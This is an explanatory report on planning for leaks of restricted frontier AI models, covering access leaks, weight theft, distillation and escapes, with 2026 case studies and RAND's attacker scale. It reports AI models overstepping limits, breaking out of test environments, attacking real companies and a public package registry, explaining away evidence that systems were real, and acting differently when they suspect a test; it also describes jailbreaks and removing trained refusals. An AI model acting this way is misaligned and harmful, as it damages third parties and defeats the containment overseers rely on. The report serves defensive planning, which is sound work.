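# Planning for leaks of restricted frontier AI models

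## What a restricted model is and how restrictions can fail

A restricted AI model is one whose developer or government limits its use to selected people or organisations because others could use it to cause harm. The leading American developers began restricting models in 2026, mostly because they were worried about hacking. Conger reported in *Autonomous Threat* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a model called Mythos in April to a small group of organisations so that they could defend themselves against cyberattacks. OpenAI soon did much the same with its own cybersecurity model before releasing it more broadly, and in July Google gave one to a small group of testing partners.

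Restrictions like these work only as long as people without approval can't get access. A leak is any event that puts a restricted model, or most of its dangerous capability, beyond the limits set for it. Companies and governments planning for such models have to allow for leaks, so they need to know exactly what can leak.

### Weights, hosting and selected users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. RAND, a US research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Running the model means using the weights to do arithmetic on the user's text, so a person who has the file and enough hardware needs little else from the developer.

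Much therefore depends on who holds the file. With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines run by the developer or a cloud partner, and users send requests and get answers back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that starts with models no outsider can use and moves through chat applications and programming interfaces, some of which let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without receiving the weights. Further along are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

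Anthropic hosted its first restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a "gated research preview", which participants could reach through Anthropic's own interface or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Eleven partner organisations joined at launch and over 40 more received access. Anthropic later invited about 150 others, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. A restricted model can therefore be available to about two hundred organisations, each with its own staff and passwords.

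Anthropic said it imposed the limit because AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A list of such flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so it matters who gets it first. The other main reason is biological risk. When Anthropic launched a later model, Mythos 5, it reported that its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

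US officials had names for this kind of limit before Mythos existed. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, distinguishes "structured access", in which rules determine who may do what with a model, from "staged release", in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. NTIA also warned that limits on weights make it harder for outsiders to study a model's safety, and achieve little if other countries that can build similar models do not impose them too. Governments can also impose limits on access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government had approved this and lifted export controls on the model.

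Planning is complicated by the fact that, since June 2026, Anthropic's restricted and public models have been the same model with different safeguards, the measures that limit what users can get. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Mythos 5 for a small group on the same day, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also describes a single underlying model. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and pass those on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that November's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work on the same principle.

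A thief who took the weights of the public model would therefore have the restricted one as well. A reliable jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, would also give users of the public version some of what the restriction withholds, without anyone stealing a login. A framework that guards only the list of vetted customers would miss both routes. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In the same post, it acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief trial, and that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

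### Four kinds of leak

In an **access leak**, unauthorised people use the model on the developer's or a partner's systems. They might get in with a borrowed login or an educated guess at the model's online location. Such a guess helped outsiders get into Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. The weights stay on those systems and the developer can close the account, but it cannot take back what the intruders have already learned. If they used the model to develop a working attack on a hospital's software, they could still use that attack after the account was closed. A jailbreak of a public version is also an access leak, because it exposes the withheld capability on systems that the developer still controls.

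In a **weight leak**, a copy of the model's weights leaves the developer's control, whether through a break-in, an employee, or a legitimate recipient who passes the file on. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because a state that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep it secret. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. RAND grades this kind of security on a five-level scale.

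**Distillation** can copy part of a model's capability without the theft of any files. Someone collects the model's outputs in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but accuses competitors of covertly distilling Anthropic's. According to Deep Learning With The Wolf's *The Behavioral Leak*, Anthropic claimed that this involved roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, with no weights reported stolen.

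It is hard to tell how much capability distillation transfers. In July 2026 senior US officials accused the makers of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that no outsider knows how much of Kimi's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. Blocking dangerous requests may not prevent the transfer of restricted skills. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cybersecurity strength to its general skill with complex software. If that is right, a competitor who distils only harmless coding answers from the public version may still gain some of the skill that the restriction was meant to withhold.

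An **escape** occurs when a model acts on systems outside the environment meant to confine it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an isolated environment, with their refusals deliberately reduced. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that connected this environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's solutions. A model can do damage elsewhere through a network connection even if its weights never leave its developer's machines.

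Anthropic tried to measure this tendency by running its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Help Net Security also reported that the 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

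The table compares the four on the points that a planner needs first.

| Kind of leak | Can it be undone? | Do the safeguards still work? | Is it likely to be noticed? | Who could exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access leak | The access, yes; what the intruders took away, no | Those on that version still do, but a restricted version has some of them switched off | Fairly likely if the developer keeps and examines usage records; less so if the login is valid | Anyone who obtains a login, including people of modest skill |
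| Weight leak | No | No: outside controls are gone, and the holder can remove trained refusals | At once if someone posts the file; perhaps never after a quiet theft | The thief, given enough hardware; everyone else too once the file is public |
| Distillation | The developer can ban the accounts; the trained copy remains | No: the copy has only what its maker adds | Often late, since the requests resemble ordinary use | Organisations able to train a model, then anyone if they release it |
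| Escape | The developer can stop the run; the damage remains | Perhaps not: tests of dangerous skills often switch them off | Uncertain; the victim may notice first | The model does harm without any outside user; outsiders may profit from what it exposes |

The entries on noticing are the least certain. AI News reported that distillation networks mix their requests with standard customer traffic to evade detection. For escapes, the evidence is mainly the July case, which is not encouraging. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI did not identify its own models as the attackers until days later. DW quoted Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue as saying he had already suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated.

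One kind of leak can also lead to another. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the escaped agents had penetrated OpenAI's own systems too and reached hundreds of stored secrets. In computing, secrets are usually passwords and access keys, which an access leak or a theft of weights would require. An intruder with a borrowed login could also collect outputs for distillation, and publishing the distilled model would make a copy of the capability downloadable. A plan that assigns each kind of leak to a separate team would probably miss these connections unless someone is watching for them.

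### Why safeguards do not bind whoever holds the weights

Safeguards on a hosted model sit in different places, and they fail for different reasons once someone else has the weights. Classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a person with a stolen copy can run it without them. Account bans and usage records are also lost, because the developer can't see or control a copy running on someone else's hardware. When Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban and report them because the model ran on its own systems.

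Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of the weights, so a fresh copy of a model will still refuse what the developer trained it to refuse. Cappos therefore slightly overstates the case in calling the safeguards on an open-weight model "effectively meaningless". But further training can remove these refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe how malicious users can fine-tune a model for harmful work or undo its earlier safety training. CBS News describes a related process called "abliteration", which makes a model stop refusing requests of any kind, and found more than 8,000 models listed under that word on Hugging Face. Many people lack the skill or motive to alter a model themselves, but they can use an altered copy once someone else uploads one.

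A developer can fix a weakness in a hosted model for every user at once, but it cannot make someone who holds a leaked copy install an update. A leaked copy may also make the hosted model less secure, because attackers can search the copy without interference for flaws that similar closed models also have.

Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers removed harmful material before training, so that the model never learned it. This resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. OpenAI used some techniques of this sort in the open-weight models it released in 2025, and reported that even versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The method is of limited help for a restricted model, though. Defenders want Mythos because it can find and exploit flaws, and a version that had never learned to do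 this would be of no use to them. A developer might still filter hazardous biology out of a model meant for security teams, so that a leak would expose its cyber capabilities but not dangerous biological ones.

### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of model weights, and one of the earliest, was of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread over file-sharing networks within days. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Every approved recipient could pass on the files, so nobody needed to break into Meta.

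Meta sent takedown requests against online copies and stood by its release strategy. Such requests deter casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with the model relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

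The LLaMA leak is good evidence about control over a restricted model, but poor evidence about how much harm a leak does. Meta's approval process was the only restriction, and after one upload, Meta's approvals no longer indicated who could use the model. The largest version had 65 billion weights and far less hacking ability than Mythos, and the misuse that seemed realistic at the time was spam and disinformation.

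Any framework for restricted models therefore has to specify which claims about the model's risk would remain true once the restriction has failed. The claim that the risk is low because only vetted organisations have access does not hold after any kind of leak. The claim that the risk is low because classifiers block dangerous requests may still hold if someone steals a login, provided that version of the model has its classifiers switched on, but it does not hold if someone steals the model file. The claim that the risk is low because the model cannot perform the dangerous task, even after someone trains it to try, holds after all four kinds of leak, but it is by far the hardest to establish.

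## What past failures of access control show

Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos Preview appears to have failed on the day it took effect. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private Discord channel had been using the model since 7 April, when Anthropic announced it. Most of the other failures that came to light over the following months involved a contractor, a testing partner or a hosting company, and in several the safeguards were already switched off.

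### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The group combined one member's job with information from a data breach at another company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed Bloomberg's account that the member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a way in. The group then guessed the model's online location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which came from a theft at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that Mercor's attackers had got in through a compromised third-party software tool and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The secrecy of Mythos's location therefore depended partly on a third-party tool used by Mercor, which few people would think to list among a restricted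 model's safeguards.

Keeping a model's location secret is a weak barrier. An outsider who guesses the location still can't use the model if the server checks each account's permission to use it. The reports suggest that the contractor's account had wider permissions than the job needed, or that nobody had set a separate permission for Mythos in that environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributed the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor that held access credentials.

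Anthropic confirmed much less than this at the time. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". A day later, it said it had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Everything else came from Bloomberg's source and from the group, which gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration.

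The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but it can't show what else the group had done with that access. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relayed Bloomberg's report that the group had used Mythos only for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and the source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez added that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published. The Next Web mentioned curiosity as a motive, whereas Tom's Hardware wrote that the group kept to simple tasks to avoid Anthropic's notice. The second explanation is more worrying for planners, because monitoring for dangerous requests will not flag an intruder who makes none.

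The investigation's outcome is probably in Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August, one of a series on the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the relevant passage. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic established that a handful of contractors, employed by companies that label its data, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a kind of password that lets software use a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It concluded that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

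The Next Web does not identify this as the case that Bloomberg reported, but the month, the contractors, the use of several models and the two-week period all match, since Bloomberg published exactly 14 days after the launch. The main difference is that Bloomberg's source described a guessed location and Anthropic described an API key, although an intruder might well need both. If the two cases are the same, Anthropic has since confirmed that contractors used Mythos and other models without permission, while the evidence for the Discord channel and the Mercor data still comes from Bloomberg's reporting. It would be worse if the cases are different, because contractors would have got into the same restricted model twice in a month.

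Anthropic's response took ninety minutes, but it came after about two weeks in which the company apparently did not know it had anything to contain.

The version of Mythos Preview that the contractors reached also ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and said he would worry most about distillation. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable models from December 2025 to August 2026. Both findings are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has published a check of the logs.

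David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Long lists of users do carry that risk, but the contractors in this case worked for vendors that help Anthropic develop its models, so perfect vetting of the approved companies would not have stopped them. Lindner also said that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. He offered no evidence, but an intelligence service that found the same opening would have had no reason to demonstrate it to a reporter.

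### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The Risk Report also disclosed a much larger failure on the same contractor platforms. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, according to The Next Web, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could ask the models anything in open-ended conversations.

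The cause was a single flag, a setting attached to the traffic, which Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the system neither recorded the traffic nor sent it for review. This removed the record that could have shown the blocking was off. Anyone looking for the problem later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Vetting contractors could have been a second line of defence, but Anthropic left it to the vendors. It now says that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the attackers it plans for. It concedes in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026. A red-teaming job, which involves trying to draw harmful answers out of a model, would have been enough.

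The gap ended in the same month that Anthropic learned about the API key. Investigating one may have exposed the other, although neither The Next Web nor thezvi makes that connection.

To look for misuse, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

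This is reasonable evidence that nobody misused the gap on a large scale, but weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful attacker. According to Anthropic, the easiest way in for such an attacker was a red-teaming job, where dangerous questions would have looked like part of the work. Staff read all 62 flagged transcripts that red-teaming did not explain, but only about 8% of those from red-teaming. The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content.

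Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was still open. It now says it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". So the earlier assessment had wrongly assumed that classifiers covered all of the relevant traffic. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

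thezvi thought this was the right thing to worry about. If someone told him that they had got around the classifiers, he wrote, he would now think there was a good chance that they had literally gone around them, without needing a jailbreak. The outside jailbreak testing of Fable 5 measures how hard it is to get through the classifiers. It cannot reveal a route on which they never run.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

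Developers also switch off safeguards when they test a model for dangerous skills, to measure what it can do without them. Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), accepts that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model. In July 2026 two developers disclosed that their test environments had failed to contain models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents.

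Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude could therefore reach the internet without the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models had needed to get out.

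The most serious damage came from four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

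In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

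In the third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees some sign in the three cases that newer models behave better, but warns against inferring much from them because they were not designed as a comparison.

Anthropic did not find any of these attacks until its review in July, though the earliest dated from April. The two victims it had contacted by the end of July had not detected anything either. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal did not lead anyone to the test that produced it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar cited the three-month delay and argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic says that OpenAI's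 disclosure prompted the review.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to apply elsewhere because the review covered many kinds of test and the break-ins all occurred in one partner's environments. But developers run these tests many thousands of times, so even behaviour this rare is likely to occur.

Anthropic then searched more widely and found a fourth instance of a model accessing outside systems without authorisation, as Muncaster (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that the search covered about 481 million transcripts and that the same partner had built all four tests. This suggests that how the partner set up its environments mattered a great deal.

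Sealing the environment properly would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but the model broke a limit on what it was supposed to do with that access.

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mostly blaming the set-up and not the model's motives. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. It admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It also said that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems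 were real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic suspects that these faults come partly from training in which a model can earn a reward by cheating. To test this, its researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. They then ran it through simulated scenarios, some drawing on the Hugging Face and British cases, with another language model simulating the outside world. The retrained model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that such training can produce escapes, though it cannot establish that such training produced the real ones. It gives planners a reason not to count a model's good behaviour as a barrier, because a fault in training could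 weaken that behaviour before anyone notices.

### Fireworks AI and the record on stolen weights

No one reported the loss of a model file in any of these cases. The two breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 came closer to such a loss. Fireworks provides infrastructure for running AI models and has more than 10,000 customers. At the beginning of the month, the company disclosed that hackers had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. An investigation later found that the hackers had accessed payment information and, in some cases, confidential data, datasets and partly built AI models.

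In the second breach, on 24 October, an intruder broke into the systems of an outside cloud provider that houses Fireworks' servers and accessed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks notified the affected customers, called in the security company Palo Alto Networks and informed the police, but nobody has yet identified the second attacker.

It is unclear from UNN's account whether the first group copied the models or only had the chance to, and how capable the models were. The theft of a half-finished customer service model would mainly do commercial harm. The breaches still matter for restricted models because the files were on rented infrastructure. A customer that trains a model there relies on both the hosting company and whoever houses its machines to keep their credentials secure. A framework that applies only to weight security at the developer's own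 offices would cover neither company.

Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true for finished frontier models in early November 2026. The Fireworks hack comes closest to an exception. If the hackers copied the partly built models, they stole weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they did.

Outsiders have reached internal systems at at least one leading developer, though. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a brief secondary account, reports that researchers at a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems, where they reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including messages between staff. Anthropic said that they had not accessed source code or model weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the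 activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access that day. If that account is right, the separation between ordinary office systems and the weights kept the researchers from reaching the weights.

Anthropic had been strengthening that separation since early April, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. In August it said it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to send out a very large file. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But thezvi points out that the company protects its weights only to ASL-3, a level on its own scale that excludes attacks by nation states. The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore least informative about the attackers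 most able to steal a model.

The public record is also uneven. Anthropic features in most of these cases partly because it searched its own files and published what it found. The Next Web observed that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Counting incidents by company would penalise the one that disclosed the most. But Anthropic has not disclosed everything. It asked an instance of Mythos 5 to compare the draft Risk Report with internal documents, and the model criticised the company for completely redacting an incident that it rated among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

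The table compares the main cases. Where public accounts allow, the times run from the start of each failure until someone who could stop it found out.

| Case | Which control failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview access, April 2026 | Permissions in a vendor's environment; an API key too, if the Risk Report describes the same case | Outsiders: Bloomberg's reporters, or whoever sent Anthropic the tip | About two weeks for Mythos; several weeks for the route as a whole | The access, yes; anything the intruders learned or copied, no |
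| Missing biological classifiers, May 2025 to April 2026 | A setting for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging | Anthropic, though what prompted the discovery is unclear | About eleven months | The setting, yes; answers that contractors had already received, no |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The isolation of the test environment, through an unknown software flaw | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI later recognised its own models | OpenAI took days after Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI could stop the models; it could not undo the break-in |
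| Anthropic's four test incidents, disclosed July and September 2026 | Network settings in a partner's test environments, which nobody had verified | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search | About three months for the earliest | Victims can replace stolen credentials; they cannot undo the exposure of data |
| Fireworks AI, early October 2026 | The company's internal credentials | Fireworks disclosed it; who first noticed is unclear | Not public | Fireworks can replace the credentials; nobody can recall a copied model |
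| Fireworks AI, 24 October 2026 | Security at an outside cloud provider | Fireworks disclosed it; who first noticed is unclear | Not public | The provider can close the route; nobody can recall copied files |

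## Writing down what is assumed about containment

Anthropic's February 2026 risk rating depended on a condition that the company had not checked: that its biological classifiers ran on contractor traffic.

A claim that a model's risk is low often means that the risk is low if nobody steals the weights and only approved users get access. These conditions are containment assumptions, which are stated or implied assumptions that only authorised people can use a model and that it stays where its developer put it. Anyone who relies on the claim needs to know these assumptions, because they identify the events that would make it false.

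### One rating, rewritten

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and a leak would affect some of its ratings much more than others. One rating covers the risk that individuals or small groups might use a model to help them make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible", although its tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, knew a great deal of biology and chemistry. It based the rating in large part on protections around the model: classifiers, vetting of users exempted from the classifiers, searches for jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the weights.

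Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, as low but with substantial uncertainty. It based this rating on its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not yet help even a well-resourced team, and the only protection it listed was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. Theft of Opus 4.6 would have removed much of the basis for the rating on known weapons but little of the basis for the rating on novel ones.

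A thief could still train the stolen model further. Anthropic allowed for this in the May 2025 version of its policy. Its testers had to assume that jailbreaks and weight theft were possible, and therefore test models without the safety training that might hide a dangerous skill. They also had to leave a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it. Any claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous should meet the same standard.

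With its conditions written out, the February rating on known weapons might read like this:

> The risk that individuals or small groups will use Claude Opus 4.6 to make known chemical or biological weapons is very low if four conditions hold. Classifiers must check all traffic except that of users whom Anthropic has vetted and exempted. Those exempted users must not misuse the model or lose their logins to someone who would. Anthropic must find and fix any universal jailbreak before it spreads widely, and nobody who would misuse or publish the weights can have obtained a copy. The assessment covers theft by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to systems that process the weights, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover theft by states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with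 comparable resources, or employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. If any condition fails, the rating lapses, and Anthropic reassesses the risk from what the model can do without the missing protection.

The lists of thieves come from Anthropic's 2025 policy. If the company had written down the condition about classifiers in February, it would have been obvious that somebody needed to list every route people use to reach the model and confirm that the classifiers run on each.

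The rewritten claim concerns misuse by individuals and small groups, but the thieves it leaves out are mostly states, a weakness that is not visible in the short claim. In 2025 Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That is reasonable for known biological weapons, which a capable state could probably make without Claude, but only if the state keeps its copy to itself. If the state published the weights, gave them to an armed group or lost them to another thief, the individuals and small groups covered by the rating would have a model without classifiers.

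The reasoning is weaker still for Claude Mythos, because a state's own hackers would want its skill with software flaws. A claim that Mythos poses low risk would therefore have to cover theft by states or give a new reason for excluding it. The claim would also need a condition about which systems the model can reach, because Claude models that Anthropic was testing without cyber safeguards broke into real companies without having been stolen.

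### RAND's scale of attackers

A promise to protect model weights from theft means little unless the developer specifies which kinds of attacker it covers. Developers and their critics mostly do so with a scale that RAND published in 2024. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND report, which Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote. (Irregular also built the test environments from which Claude reached real companies.) The RAND researchers identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and recommended defences that would roughly achieve each.

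The levels correspond to five categories of attacker, which RAND describes partly by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers that a developer at this level can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
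| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies and similar bodies, in a standard operation | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those bodies, in a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 can concern the same country and differ partly in how badly that country wants the weights. "Secure against China" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer also states how much effort it expects China to make. SL3 is the lowest level that covers insiders, which matters when comparing it with Anthropic's promises.

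RAND sorts the 38 attack vectors into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- using compromised credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining significant access to data or networks
- gaining physical access to machines
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribing or coercing staff

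An attacker needs only one method to work, so a developer with excellent software defences can still be at a low security level if it does not check its suppliers or staff.

The RAND scale measures only how well a developer protects model weights. A developer at SL5 could still give a contractor's account too many permissions, leave a test environment open to the internet or sell outputs to someone who is distilling the model. The people who gained access to Mythos Preview in April took no weights, so a higher security level would not necessarily have kept them out. A plan that relies on a security level as evidence of containment therefore covers only one of the four kinds of leak.

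### Who counted as an insider at Anthropic

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out the safeguards and security needed for dangerous capabilities. Some laws now require developers to publish one, and groups such as SaferAI score them. Anthropic's 2025 framework was unusually explicit about attackers. Its security standard for more dangerous models, ASL-3, aimed for high protection against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the framework listed which attackers were in and out of scope.

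The list put "internal employees" in scope, but a footnote excluded the most dangerous ones. Anthropic promised robust controls only against "basic" insiders, who had no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. Anyone who had such access or could request it was a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill. Theft by an ordinary engineer who could request an hour's access was therefore out of scope.

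Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) preserves the explanation for the change. The biological danger that concerned the company was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model. For automated AI research, it mainly worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stolen weights.

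AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of AI companies' safety plans, called the exception dubious. It argued that many outside attackers can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers. It also presumed that Anthropic had added the exception at the last minute because it could not meet the old standard. The argument about hacked insiders does not depend on this guess about motive.

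That argument is the stronger one for a restricted model. A criminal group that takes over an engineer's account has the engineer's access, even though Anthropic's staff may well be trustworthy. Anthropic promised to stop criminal attacks but not insider attacks, and the 2025 policy did not settle which kind this would be.

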